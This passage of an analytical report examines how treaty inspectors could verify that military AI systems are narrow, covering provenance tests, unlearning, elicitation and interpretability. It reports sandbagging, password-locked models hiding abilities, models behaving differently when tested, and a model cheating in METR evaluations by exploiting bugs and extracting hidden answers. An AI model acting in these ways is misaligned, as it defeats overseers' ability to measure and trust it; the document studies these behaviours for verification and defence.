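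*μ* = (prompts on which both give the same token) / (all prompts).

The parent's *μ* must exceed every comparison model's by more than chance would explain. Suppose the tool agrees with Larch-7B on 50% of prompts and with the closest comparison model on 45%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 11% of the time with 300 prompts, but only about once in 20,000 tries with 3,000.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the descents they reported were real, and they found 80–90% of the real ones. At that rate, the test would miss four to eight of a state's systems if 40 of them descended from published models. Selecting prompts carefully cut the number needed to about 500 with no loss of accuracy. With more prompts, the test found more descendants but also flagged more models that merely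 resembled one another.

The method is weaker for military software than those figures suggest. In the more varied of two collections, fewer than 10% of the reported descents were real when the test used only four randomly chosen comparison models. Two independent models can agree because they were built for the same specialised job, so the intrusion tool should be compared with other intrusion models, which states do not publish. The inspector also needs direct access to the model, because the six menu commands do not accept random prompts. Finally, Nikolić and colleagues assumed that whoever modified the model was not trying to evade the test, but a cyber unit that knew about the test could alter the tool's outputs.

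Developers can also merge several models into one, which further complicates verification. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that returns a list of possible ancestors, designed to include all the true ones with at least a chosen level of confidence. If the list contains no general-purpose model, an inspector can rule out, at that confidence level, the general-purpose models that were tested.

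### Training on another model's outputs

Suppose instead that the cyber unit had Larch-7B write many worked intrusions and trained a new network to imitate them. Zhu and colleagues define such a network as independent of its teacher because it started from its own random weights. Comparing weights would therefore not link it to Larch-7B, and the inspector would need a different test. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) makes the same distinction between inheriting a model's weights and learning from its text.

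The strongest evidence comes from watermarks. A developer can slightly bias its model's word choices in a pattern that readers won't notice but a statistical test can detect. *TextSeal* (2026) trained a small student model on a teacher model's watermarked solutions to maths problems and then found the watermark in the student. In the strongest result, the probability of seeing such a pattern by chance was about 10⁻¹¹⁰. But the teacher's developer has to add the watermark before anyone collects the teacher's outputs, and a state that uses its own model as the teacher will not add one. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) accordingly describes watermark detection as a method for an auditor who controls the teacher.

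Access to the training data would also help. *Watermark Basins* (2026), which looks for watermarks through queries alone, treats one existing test as idealised because it runs the suspect model on that model's training text. An outsider does not have that text, but a treaty could give it to an inspector.

For the recogniser, *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a method for image classifiers that requires the student's weights and query access to the suspected teacher. The method is less reliable when the teacher had little influence on the student. All these tests require the inspector to have a particular teacher in mind already, so a declared training set may be more useful than any of them.

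### Training only on the task

A system derived from a general-purpose model may still be narrow. Developers can try to produce a narrow system in four main ways: training a network from scratch on task data, filtering a broader training set, suppressing abilities in a finished model, or distilling the wanted abilities into a new network. An inspector needs to know how much further training it would take to restore the general ability.

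A network trained only on labelled vehicles has no general abilities to recover, and giving it any would mean training a general-purpose model. But some skills may be hard to learn through narrow training. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks on a puzzle made up of smaller puzzles. Of 40 networks trained on the parts and the whole together, 27 learned the whole. None of the 40 trained on the whole alone had learned it after 2 billion examples. They call the puzzle fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad range of text. The recogniser probably doesn't either, but the intrusion tool may need broad training because it has to read manuals and write programs.

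Michaud and colleagues also compared ways to make a small model that predicts Python code. Pruning a general-purpose model and briefly retraining it took less data than training or distilling a new one. An origin rule would therefore forbid what may be the most efficient way to build a specialised system. However, pruning does not reliably remove skills. In the puzzle networks, a little more training often revived a skill they had tried to prune away. In the Python experiment, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant, which suggests that skills are spread throughout a network.

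### Filtering the training data

A maker who needs a broad model can leave unwanted subjects out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and removed documents that mentioned hazardous biology, about 8–9% of the total under their strictest filter. The filtered models scored no worse on unrelated subjects, and they did no better than guessing on a biology test made harder by preventing them from comparing answer options.

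O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing subject. The models' scores stayed low through 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples), or about 305 million tokens. The researchers say this is more than ten times the training that earlier safeguards withstood, but "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Always picking the longest answer earned 46% on the original multiple-choice test, and the target for their unfiltered model was only 50%, so they used questions that were harder to guess.

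Filtering can be bypassed without further training. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well. If the intrusion tool had never learned about power grids but could read, an operator could put a grid manual in its prompt.

Filtering may have a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical tokens from the training data of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model did as poorly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. Filtering by document is crude because models learn from fragments. In 2019, Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 had picked up basic French from stray phrases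 in English documents. An inspector who wants to confirm that a system's training data contained no French would have to search inside the documents.

### Suppressing abilities afterwards

Unlearning is further training that aims to make a finished model bad at a chosen subject while leaving its other abilities intact. It takes much less computation than filtering because developers don't have to repeat the original training, but it is also much easier to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred training steps or fewer.

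The researchers also tested whether suppressed knowledge returns when nobody is trying to recover it. They suppressed an unfiltered model's biology knowledge with a method that scrambles its internal signals on that subject, then continued training it on harmless encyclopedia text. The knowledge quickly returned, whereas the filtered models' scores did not change. A cyber unit that had suppressed its tool's wider abilities could accidentally restore some of them in a routine update.

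Suppression did stop models from using a passage supplied in the prompt, which filtering could not do. But no combination of safeguards in the study withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

### Distilling into a new network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a way to make unlearning last. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model until its outputs nearly matched those of the English-only model, even on Korean text. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third network, trained from random initial weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did.

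An inspector can't tell from a model's answers alone whether an ability is gone or only suppressed, because two models can give almost the same answers and still differ greatly in how quickly an ability returns.

The method also worked when the teacher was a general model that had gone through ordinary unlearning, although a poor teacher gave a poorer result. A full distillation takes about as much computing as training a new model. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues mixed random noise into a copy of the unlearned model's weights and trained the copy to imitate the unlearned model. At the strongest setting, the copy was as slow to relearn as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% as much computing.

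Distillation can both narrow a system and hide its origin. An origin rule that treats distillation as derivation would also ban one of the better ways to remove general ability permanently.

### Recovery cost as a measure

These experiments suggest a way to measure narrowness. A system's recovery cost could be the least further training, in tokens, that brings it to an agreed score on an agreed set of unrelated tasks. Larger networks may need different amounts for reasons unrelated to their ancestry, so it makes sense to compare the system with a new network of the same design:

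*r* = *N*(system) / *N*(new network),

where *N* is the number of tokens each needs to reach the agreed score. If *r* is close to 1, the ancestor has left nothing useful behind. If it is close to 0, the general ability is already present or easy to restore. Suppose the cyber unit suppressed everything except intrusion, and an inspector restored twenty other tasks with 50 million tokens. If a new network needed 500 billion, *r* would be 0.0001, and calling the tool narrow would be misleading.

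The measure would treat the recogniser more fairly than an origin rule does. A maker that cut it down from a general-purpose model could show that restoring the other abilities takes as much training as starting again. Failing to restore them would not prove this, because a better method might succeed. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about their own attacks. Those attacks also used only 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the original training, so even if nobody finds a better method, their result leaves nearly the whole range of *r* open.

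A state can also put far more computing power into an attack than a laboratory can. Each attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. A state with 1,000 such chips would have 720,000 chip-hours in a month, about 21,000 times as many. At the same speed, it could train on roughly 6.5 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as the original models were trained on. A treaty that required a system to withstand training on a fixed number of tokens would have to set the number so high that the state could train a new general-purpose model for the same price.

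O'Brien and colleagues hope that a shortage of good data will slow attackers down, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Such a shortage may slow attackers in specialised biology, but it does little to stop them from restoring a model's general abilities, because ordinary text on every subject is available in bulk.

Recovery cost is also a property of a set of weights, and the owner of a fielded system may be able to load different ones. The measure is useful only alongside a rule that fixes which weights the system may run, for instance by recording their hash at the inspection.

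### One subject or general ability

The experiments on filtering, and most of those on suppression, removed one subject from a broad model. But an inspector of a narrow system wants a model that has kept one ability and lost the others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because they come from a small part of the training data, and that it works less well for general tendencies such as rudeness. General ability draws on almost all of the data, so their results are weak evidence that a maker could filter it out and keep a useful tool.

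Lee and colleagues came closer. They removed a whole language in one experiment and multiplication and division in another, but their language models were about 70 times smaller than the intrusion tool. Michaud and colleagues tried to keep only one skill, predicting Python code, but did not measure what else their pruned models could do.

Michaud and colleagues also ask whether a general-purpose model is a large collection of separate skills or applies one common method to everything. The answer may decide whether a strong narrow system is possible. If the model is a collection of skills, the cyber unit could in principle transfer only those it needs for intrusion, and the resulting tool could have a high *r*. If the model applies one method, the method that makes the tool good at intrusion would also make it quick to learn other things, so every tool good enough to field would have a low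 *r*, whatever its maker had removed.

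## What capability tests can and cannot show

Ancestry shows where a model came from, and the effort needed to restore its abilities depends on the skill of the person trying. To learn what a system can do, an inspector has to give it tasks and mark the answers. Checking that the system is narrow requires tasks outside its intended job, which most tests don't cover.

### Testing for breadth

The tasks should be far from the system's declared function. A good vehicle recogniser might recognise buses it never saw in training without having any general ability, so questions about arithmetic, law or French reveal more. The tasks should also be easy, because a system that fails easy tasks outside its function is unlikely to manage harder ones. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses the same reasoning when it advises developers to test the least demanding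 routes to harm first.

An inspector can catch a broad system without testing every kind of task. Suppose a system is competent at 20 of the 50 kinds of task in the breadth ceiling. If the inspector draws eight kinds at random, there is about a 1% chance that the system is competent at none of them. But certifying that a system stays under a ceiling of three requires testing all 50, since any kind the inspector skips could put the system over the limit.

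The tasks must also fit the system's inputs and outputs. The recogniser takes pictures and returns one of 16 vehicle types, so the inspector can photograph a written question with 16 possible answers, each printed beside a vehicle type. If the inspector shuffles the pairings every time, a system that cannot read will be right about once in 16 tries, even if it favours some vehicle types. On 20 questions of one kind, a system that guesses gets one or two right, and a system that just reaches the competence mark of 0.5 gets about 11. Covering all 50 kinds would take 1,000 pictures.

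The inspector can check whether the test works by running it on two reference systems, one known to be narrow and one known to be general. The narrow one could be a recogniser that the inspector trained from random weights on labelled vehicles. The general one could be a small image-and-text model adapted to answer with the same 16 labels. If the general system fails, the format hides general ability, so the inspected recogniser's failure is not evidence that it is narrow. If the narrow system does well, the questions contain clues to their answers.

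Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, supplies the arithmetic for this comparison. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one trial succeeds if the system is general, and *q*₀ the chance if it is narrow. After *n* failures in a row, the odds that the system is general change by a factor of

Λ = [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

If the general reference succeeds 60% of the time and the narrow one 2%, five failures divide the odds by about 90. If both succeed 2% of the time, Λ is 1, and even a million failures would leave the odds unchanged. A wide gap between the two rates matters far more than a long test. In one of Kaur's examples, the rates are 90% and 10%, and a single failure divides the odds by nine. A test with rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 failures to do the same.

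### What zero successes prove

Three hundred straight failures put an upper limit of about 1% on a system's success rate, but only for tasks from the same pool, run with the same set-up.

If the inspector draws 300 tasks at random from the 50 kinds, a system that always succeeds at one kind and always fails at the rest will succeed on 2% of the pool, so it has only a 0.2% chance of failing all 300. If it succeeds at that one kind only a tenth of the time, the chance of failing all 300 rises to 55%. The test also provides no evidence about abilities the pool doesn't cover, such as chess if the pool contains no chess tasks.

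As Kaur points out, the scoring rule is also part of the set-up. The trials may not be independent. If a system adopts one policy for the whole session, such as feigning inability, 300 failures have a single cause and provide little more evidence than one. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and answer differently than it would in use.

Breadth is still a favourable case for testing, because the tasks that matter for a treaty would be those at which a system succeeds at least half the time. Rare abilities are much harder to rule out. Kaur calculates that if a system failed 100,000 times in a row, the odds that its success rate is one in 100,000 rather than one in 200,000 would fall by less than half.

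A recogniser with no hidden abilities should get about 19 of 300 16-way questions right by guessing. The chance that it gets none right is about four in a billion, so a score of zero would suggest that something in the system can read the questions and is avoiding the right answers. A system designed to hide this ability more carefully would get about 19 right, which this check could not distinguish from guessing.

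### Turning failures into an inability argument

A test score is a lower bound on a system's ability. To treat it as an upper bound, the inspector must also assume that the testers came close to the best performance anyone could get from the system, and that neither the system nor its owner held anything back.

Goemans and colleagues call the result an inability argument, meaning that the system cannot do something "even absent any safeguards". Their template is a partial safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Nuclear power, aviation and railways already use safety cases. The template argues that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and it works downwards from that claim:

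1. The developer lists ways the model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.
2. For each, the developer chooses proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a computer system.
3. Human performance sets the threshold. The model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
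4. The developer runs the tests and argues that they did not under-elicit the model.

The fourth step contains the extra premise. Goemans and colleagues split it into two claims, that the evaluators tried hard enough and that the model did not deliberately underperform (sandbagging). They assume, without support, that tests can understate a model's capabilities in only these two ways. When the threat is the most capable attackers, they want evaluators to combine better prompts, tools, agent software and fine-tuning until further rounds bring little improvement. One of the "defeaters" they list, meaning reasons the argument might fail, is that a nation-state may have better training data than the evaluators, which would apply to every treaty inspection.

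The same template would work for arguing that a system is narrow, with the 50 kinds of task replacing the attack scenarios, but the claim would be harder to defend. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition under which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A developer with little evidence can therefore restrict the application, but an inspector cannot, because a narrowness claim has to hold for uses nobody declared.

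In their template, Goemans and colleagues treated each claim as true or false and suggested that others attach probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) did so for a cyber misuse case and warned that overall confidence could fall toward zero. That result assumed that the claims were independent and all had to hold. Under those conditions, ten claims at 95% each give 60% overall confidence, and twenty give 36%.

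*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between controls that stop a system from using an ability and limits within the model itself. Its example of such a limit is training that makes the model refuse, which it uses to support the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Refusal is a poor basis for that claim because further training can remove it. An inspector should treat a refusal as a sign that the ability may be present.

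In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask whoever makes a safety case to search for its simplifications and justify each one as true enough for the decision. In a case that a system is narrow, one such simplification is the claim that 50 kinds of task represent all tasks. They also observe that developers of general-purpose models don't currently supply safety cases for the models they sell, though customers would benefit if they did.

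*What Lies Beyond Perception* proves that if a model exactly imitates a weaker one, an evaluator who sees only its behaviour cannot tell them apart. Any argument from behaviour alone that a model lacks a capability must therefore assume that the model cooperates. The proof does not cover evaluators who train the model further or examine its internals, though internal probes have blind spots too. It also does not establish how hard exact imitation would be in practice.

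### How much the set-up changes a score

Two results from 2026 show how large the gap between set-ups can be, even when nobody is hiding anything.

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, so the test comes close to measuring competence at tasks a system was not built for. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and its task. The standard one lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two best scores came from different reasoning settings. With reasoning set to "low" in both harnesses,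 Astra scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

OpenAI had already run into this problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's puzzlement at the model's low scores. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI knew its model well and wanted a high score, so it looked for the missing settings. The owner of a supposedly narrow system knows that system just as well but wants a low score, so it lacks OpenAI's incentive to look.

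Having two harnesses also makes misleading comparisons easy. Astra's 99.9% circulated widely beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. An inspector would make the same mistake by giving the reference systems a better harness than the system under inspection.

The choice of scoring rule can matter even more. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

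| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when the question is whether a model can do the set task. But it gives an inspector who wants an upper bound on ability too low an estimate, because a system that breaks into its own test has demonstrated a skill its owner may not have declared.

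### Abilities hidden on purpose

To test whether elicitation can recover a hidden ability, researchers need models known to have one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the programming experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password.

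For tasks that need long answers, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden capability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one locked subject also tended to unlock others, even those with different passwords. Without good examples, rewarding the model for right answers usually worked too. This did badly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated one so weak that it rarely produced a right answer to reward.

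In a follow-up study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two hid abilities, and the other three had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the two without training any model. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one model that hid abilities and wrongly flagging all three that did not. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

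Yet in the same study, training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every model that was hiding its abilities. The auditors still struggled because the training sometimes also raised the honest models' scores, so a rise didn't prove concealment. This ambiguity matters less under a narrowness limit, which concerns what a system can do, not why it failed a test. If one example is enough to make the intrusion tool translate French, the ability was either there or almost there. The inspector can apply the same training to the known narrow system to check that the example isn't teaching the skill from scratch.

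However, the demonstration has to come from a task on which the model is underperforming. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on other tasks failed to bring out its hidden abilities, and Greenblatt and colleagues had little success with examples from subjects they had not locked. An inspector who doesn't know which abilities the owner hid therefore needs examples of all 50 kinds.

Adding random noise to a model's weights requires no examples. *What Lies Beyond Perception* discusses 2025 experiments by Tice and colleagues in which models working at their true level got worse as the noise grew, while models instructed to underperform improved in all 17 pairings of model and test.

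Both groups caution that password locks may be easier to undo than other kinds of concealment. Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to simulate a developer who sets out to deceive auditors, as a state keeping a banned ability would, and who might also make the model resist further training. The results show that an inspector without permission to train the system is unlikely to get past a deliberate lock, but that an inspector with permission can defeat at least the simple ones.

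### The Volkswagen precedent

Greenblatt and colleagues compare a laboratory that hides abilities from auditors to Volkswagen. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had put software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment.

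An inspector can apply part of that remedy by choosing when to test, using a unit from service, and feeding it inputs through its own camera or network connection. But a car produces exhaust on every journey, while a system with a hidden ability might not use it until somebody enters a password. Watching the fusion platform for a month would reveal only the abilities its operators used that month.

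US law also bans the cheating software itself, which it calls a defeat device. A treaty could likewise ban any mechanism that makes a system perform worse under inspection. Inspectors might find such a mechanism in ordinary code, but they can't find one trained into a model's weights by reading code.

### A test plan for the recogniser

The recogniser is cheap to test because it is small, fast and easy to copy.

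1. Pick a munition at random from stock and copy every set of weights on it, in case a second model is stored beside the declared one.
2. Load the two reference models onto identical hardware.
3. Show all three the thousand picture questions, 20 of each kind, through the camera.
4. Retest any kind in which the recogniser gets six or more right. A guesser reaches six about once in 1,000 sets of 20, so about one honest recogniser in 20 will need a retest. A system at the competence mark falls short of six about once in 100.
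5. Check for scores that are too low. Guessing should give about 62 right answers in 1,000, and fewer than 40 would happen less than once in 500 honest tests.
6. For each kind, train a fresh copy of each model on a few worked examples, then give it 20 new questions. Replace the recogniser's output layer if 16 labels are too restrictive.

The recogniser passes if its scores stay close to those of the narrow reference throughout, including after the training. The premises of an inability argument would still need defending, but here they are fairly modest. If the maker's records show that the model was trained only on labelled vehicles, the test serves as a check on those records.

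### A test plan for the intrusion tool

For the intrusion tool, the inspector should bypass the six-command menu and send prompts directly to the model, because an inability argument cannot rely on safeguards. The parties must also agree in advance which tasks belong to the declared function. Intrusion involves reading manuals and writing programs, and the cyber unit may argue that it also involves translation, because opponents label their files in their own languages.

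Testing should begin with easy requests outside that list, such as summarising a news report, planning a delivery route or explaining a tax rule. A tool made from Larch-7B would probably manage several of these immediately. The inspector could stop once the tool has done four unrelated kinds of task competently, since that exceeds a ceiling of three. This might take an afternoon.

If the system fails every test, the inspector moves on to more expensive ones. The inspector adds noise to the weights, then trains copies on good examples of each kind of task, using several hundred examples for multiple-choice tasks. Training does not show what a model gains from tools, so the inspector also connects a code interpreter, a document search and agent software that lets the model work in many steps. The test machines need strict isolation, because a system built to break into computers may attack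 the computer that marks its answers. If it succeeds, the inspector should record that as a test result.

The inspectors' skill also needs testing. A third party could take a published general-purpose model of similar size, lock it with a password and secretly include it among the systems under inspection. If the inspectors clear the locked model, their clearance of the intrusion tool means little. If they unlock nine out of ten such models, the parties have a rough idea of how much to trust a clean result, provided the cyber unit's lock is no better than the third party's.

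A narrow reference model is harder to find, and a strong intrusion model without wider abilities may not exist. Testing an untrained network of the same design could show how much a network can learn from the worked examples alone, but not how a capable, narrow tool would score.

Goemans and colleagues suggest setting a conservative threshold in case attackers can elicit more than the evaluators. The parties might lower the competence mark for such tools from 0.5 to 0.3. The owner of a tool that passed would then need to improve it considerably before it became competent at other work. This margin would cover small gains from better prompts, but not a jump like the one Project Naptime got from GPT-4 Turbo.

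## Whether looking inside a model can prove a capability is absent

A cyber unit can train its intrusion tool to give misleading answers, but the network still has to compute every answer. As the tool reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, and an inspector who has the weights can record them all. Interpretability researchers use activations and weights to work out what a model is computing. An inspector would like to use the same methods to confirm that the tool cannot translate French or plan a delivery route.

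### Probes, features and circuits

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. To look for French, an inspector could record the tool's activations on a thousand French sentences and a thousand English ones, then train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations carry information about the language, but the tool may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often describe a correlation as if it were a mechanism. To show that a layer produces a behaviour, somebody has to change the layer and see whether the behaviour changes. A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

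Single units in a network tend to respond to several unrelated things, so an inspector can't find out whether a model knows French by looking for one unit that represents it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the most popular method for dealing with this. Researchers train a second, small network to rewrite a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, with only a few active at a time, and then to rebuild the activations from that list. They label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

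Even if no feature on the list represents French, the model may still know the language, because the list can be incomplete. When researchers inserted a list of 16 million features into GPT-4, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Much of the error was predictable from the activations, which suggests that the method misses some kinds of structure altogether. The list also depends on the text used to build it. Sharkey and colleagues report that lists built from general text usually had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while lists built from chats did. A list built only from records of intrusions might likewise have no French feature, even if the model knew French.

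Circuit analysis looks for the parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour, usually by disabling parts and watching what stops. It needs a behaviour to start from, so if the tool never speaks French, there is nothing to trace. It can also miss parts that matter. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, studied a tiny network in which one skill depended on an attention head and three other units. The skill survived when they switched off only the attention heads or only the other units, so an analyst who tested one group at a time could have concluded that neither was involved.

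A newer method trains a language model to describe activations in words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites a finding that the standard benchmarks for such descriptions can be solved without access to the activations. An inspector therefore can't assume that a fluent description of the intrusion tool's inner workings is based on the tool's activations.

### Two states that a probe cannot tell apart

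*What Lies Beyond Perception* shows that a probe can establish that a network distinguishes two inputs, but can establish that it doesn't only if the probe preserves every difference in the activations it reads. If the probe gives different readings for the two inputs, their activations must have differed. If the readings are the same, the activations may have been identical, or the probe may have given the same reading for different activations.

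Suppose one layer of the recogniser has two units. A picture of a lorry beside the word "oui" produces the state (2, 1), and the same lorry beside "non" produces (1, 2). A probe that adds the two numbers gets 3 both times, so the inspector reports that the recogniser can't distinguish the words. But the next layer may subtract the second number from the first, giving 1 for "oui" and −1 for "non", and use the result to assign a different label to each.

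A second probe that subtracts the two numbers would have detected this, because the sum and the difference together determine both numbers. If two pictures gave the same readings on both probes, their states would be identical. The later layers would then have to treat the pictures alike, as long as everything they receive passes through this layer.

An inspector with the weights can always build a probe that loses no information, by copying every activation in the layer. But two different pictures almost never produce exactly the same activations, since a slight change in the light will alter some of them. The probe will therefore show that the recogniser separates nearly every picture from every other, including pictures of different French sentences, even if it can't read French. *What Lies Beyond Perception* points out that a program that merely copied its input would separate every input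 and be competent at nothing. A probe that summarises the activations usefully has to discard some information, so it can't prove that a capability is absent.

An inspector can prove that a capability is absent if the system discards the information it requires in a fixed, visible step, as a camera that records no colour does. If the recogniser's software shrank every frame until small print was unreadable, an inspector could confirm that from a few lines of code, but an operator could get around this limit by holding up the question in larger letters.

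### Trusting a replacement network

The features an inspector reads belong to the second, simpler network, which stands in for part of the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this an interpretable replacement network and ask when its features can be trusted. They replaced words in sentences with synonyms and compared the 20 strongest features before and after, in models from five open-weight families. In the worst case, a layer of GPT-2, replacing one word left an overlap equivalent to 8 or 9 of the 20 features. A full paraphrase left about 2. In their illustration, the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen described pathogens before rewording and workplace culture afterward.

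Part of the change came from the models themselves. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word after 21% of the single-synonym swaps, so even a perfect replacement would have shown some different features. To separate the two effects, Ladner and Althoff measured how far a replacement can drift from the layer it stands in for. They built a region around the activations of a sentence and its rewordings, then used a verifier, a program that proves statements about networks, to find a number δ such that

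|layer's output − replacement's output| ≤ δ

for every number in the output and every point in the region. The smaller δ is, the more faithful the replacement.

In the first layers of GPT-2, the proven δ was below 1 for one kind of replacement, which is about as large as the changes that rewording caused in the model itself. The proven δ was larger in later layers. Attacks on those layers also found large gaps, so the larger bounds were not only due to the verifier overestimating. Ladner and Althoff then retrained one replacement with the verifier's bound as part of the training goal and cut δ by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest under rewording.

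Under their framework, an auditor can rely on an interpretation when δ is small throughout the region and the main features provably stay active, but they don't say how small δ must be. Their guarantee covers one layer at a time, and the regions were still too small to link the layers into a proof about a whole model. They add that a faithful replacement may be incomplete, because it may have too few features to represent the one the auditor is worried about. A δ that stays large after retraining is a warning sign of this, so an inspector can at least use the method to spot a bad replacement.

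### Proofs of what a network does

Formal verification is the best case for looking inside a model, because a proof covers every input in a region, including those nobody thought to try. The field is established enough to have held seven competitions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest, in which the organisers ran every tool on the same standard hardware.

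In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an understanding of how a network works to prove how well it performs. They trained 151 very small language-model-style networks to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Checking all 16.8 million possible inputs takes about 140 trillion operations per network, and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. They had found that the networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Using this in the proof let them guarantee an average accuracy of at least 95% with only about 34 million operations. A proof with about 2 million operations guaranteed only 70%.

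The guarantee weakens because the explanation is incomplete. The proof must assume the worst case for every unexplained part of the network, and these worst cases compound through the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a useful test of any explanation, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee with less computation.

Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on performance, but an inspector wants an upper bound. Their template can supply one in principle, because the score can be anything with a formal definition. If the score counted wrong answers, a proof that the intrusion tool gets at least 90% of French translations wrong would show that it gets at most 10% right. The proof would have to assume that every unexplained part of the network helps the tool translate. It also couldn't rely on checking every input, because a ten-word prompt from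 a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷ possibilities.

Work on image networks is closer to the recogniser's case. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that find a circuit within a vision model and prove that it agrees with the whole model throughout a continuous region of inputs. If a small circuit were proved to do all the recogniser's labelling within a region, the inspector would know that the rest of the network adds nothing there, though it could still do something else on inputs outside the region.

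### Certified edits

Uddin and colleagues come closest to what an inspector needs. They disable part of a network with two skills and prove that, for every input in a region, one skill is gone and the other survives. Each skill is a rule that a computer can check, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by five. They count a skill as removed if the output signalling it never rises above zero in the region, and as preserved if its output stays on the correct side of zero.

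The researchers use two kinds of prover. An exact solver turns the network into a set of linear conditions and searches for an input that breaks the claim. If it establishes that no such input exists, it has proved the claim. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of on–off choices inside the network, so for a standard language-model design the researchers switch to bound propagation, which carries guaranteed upper and lower limits from layer to layer. Any claim this method proves is true, though it may fail to prove some true claims.

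The table gives three of their networks. The radius is how far the numbers representing the input can move beyond the stated region before the guarantee no longer holds. The first row's radius applies to raw inputs and the other two to the internal codes for words, so the first can't be compared with the others.

| Network | Prover | Removal radius | Preservation radius |
|---|---|---|---|
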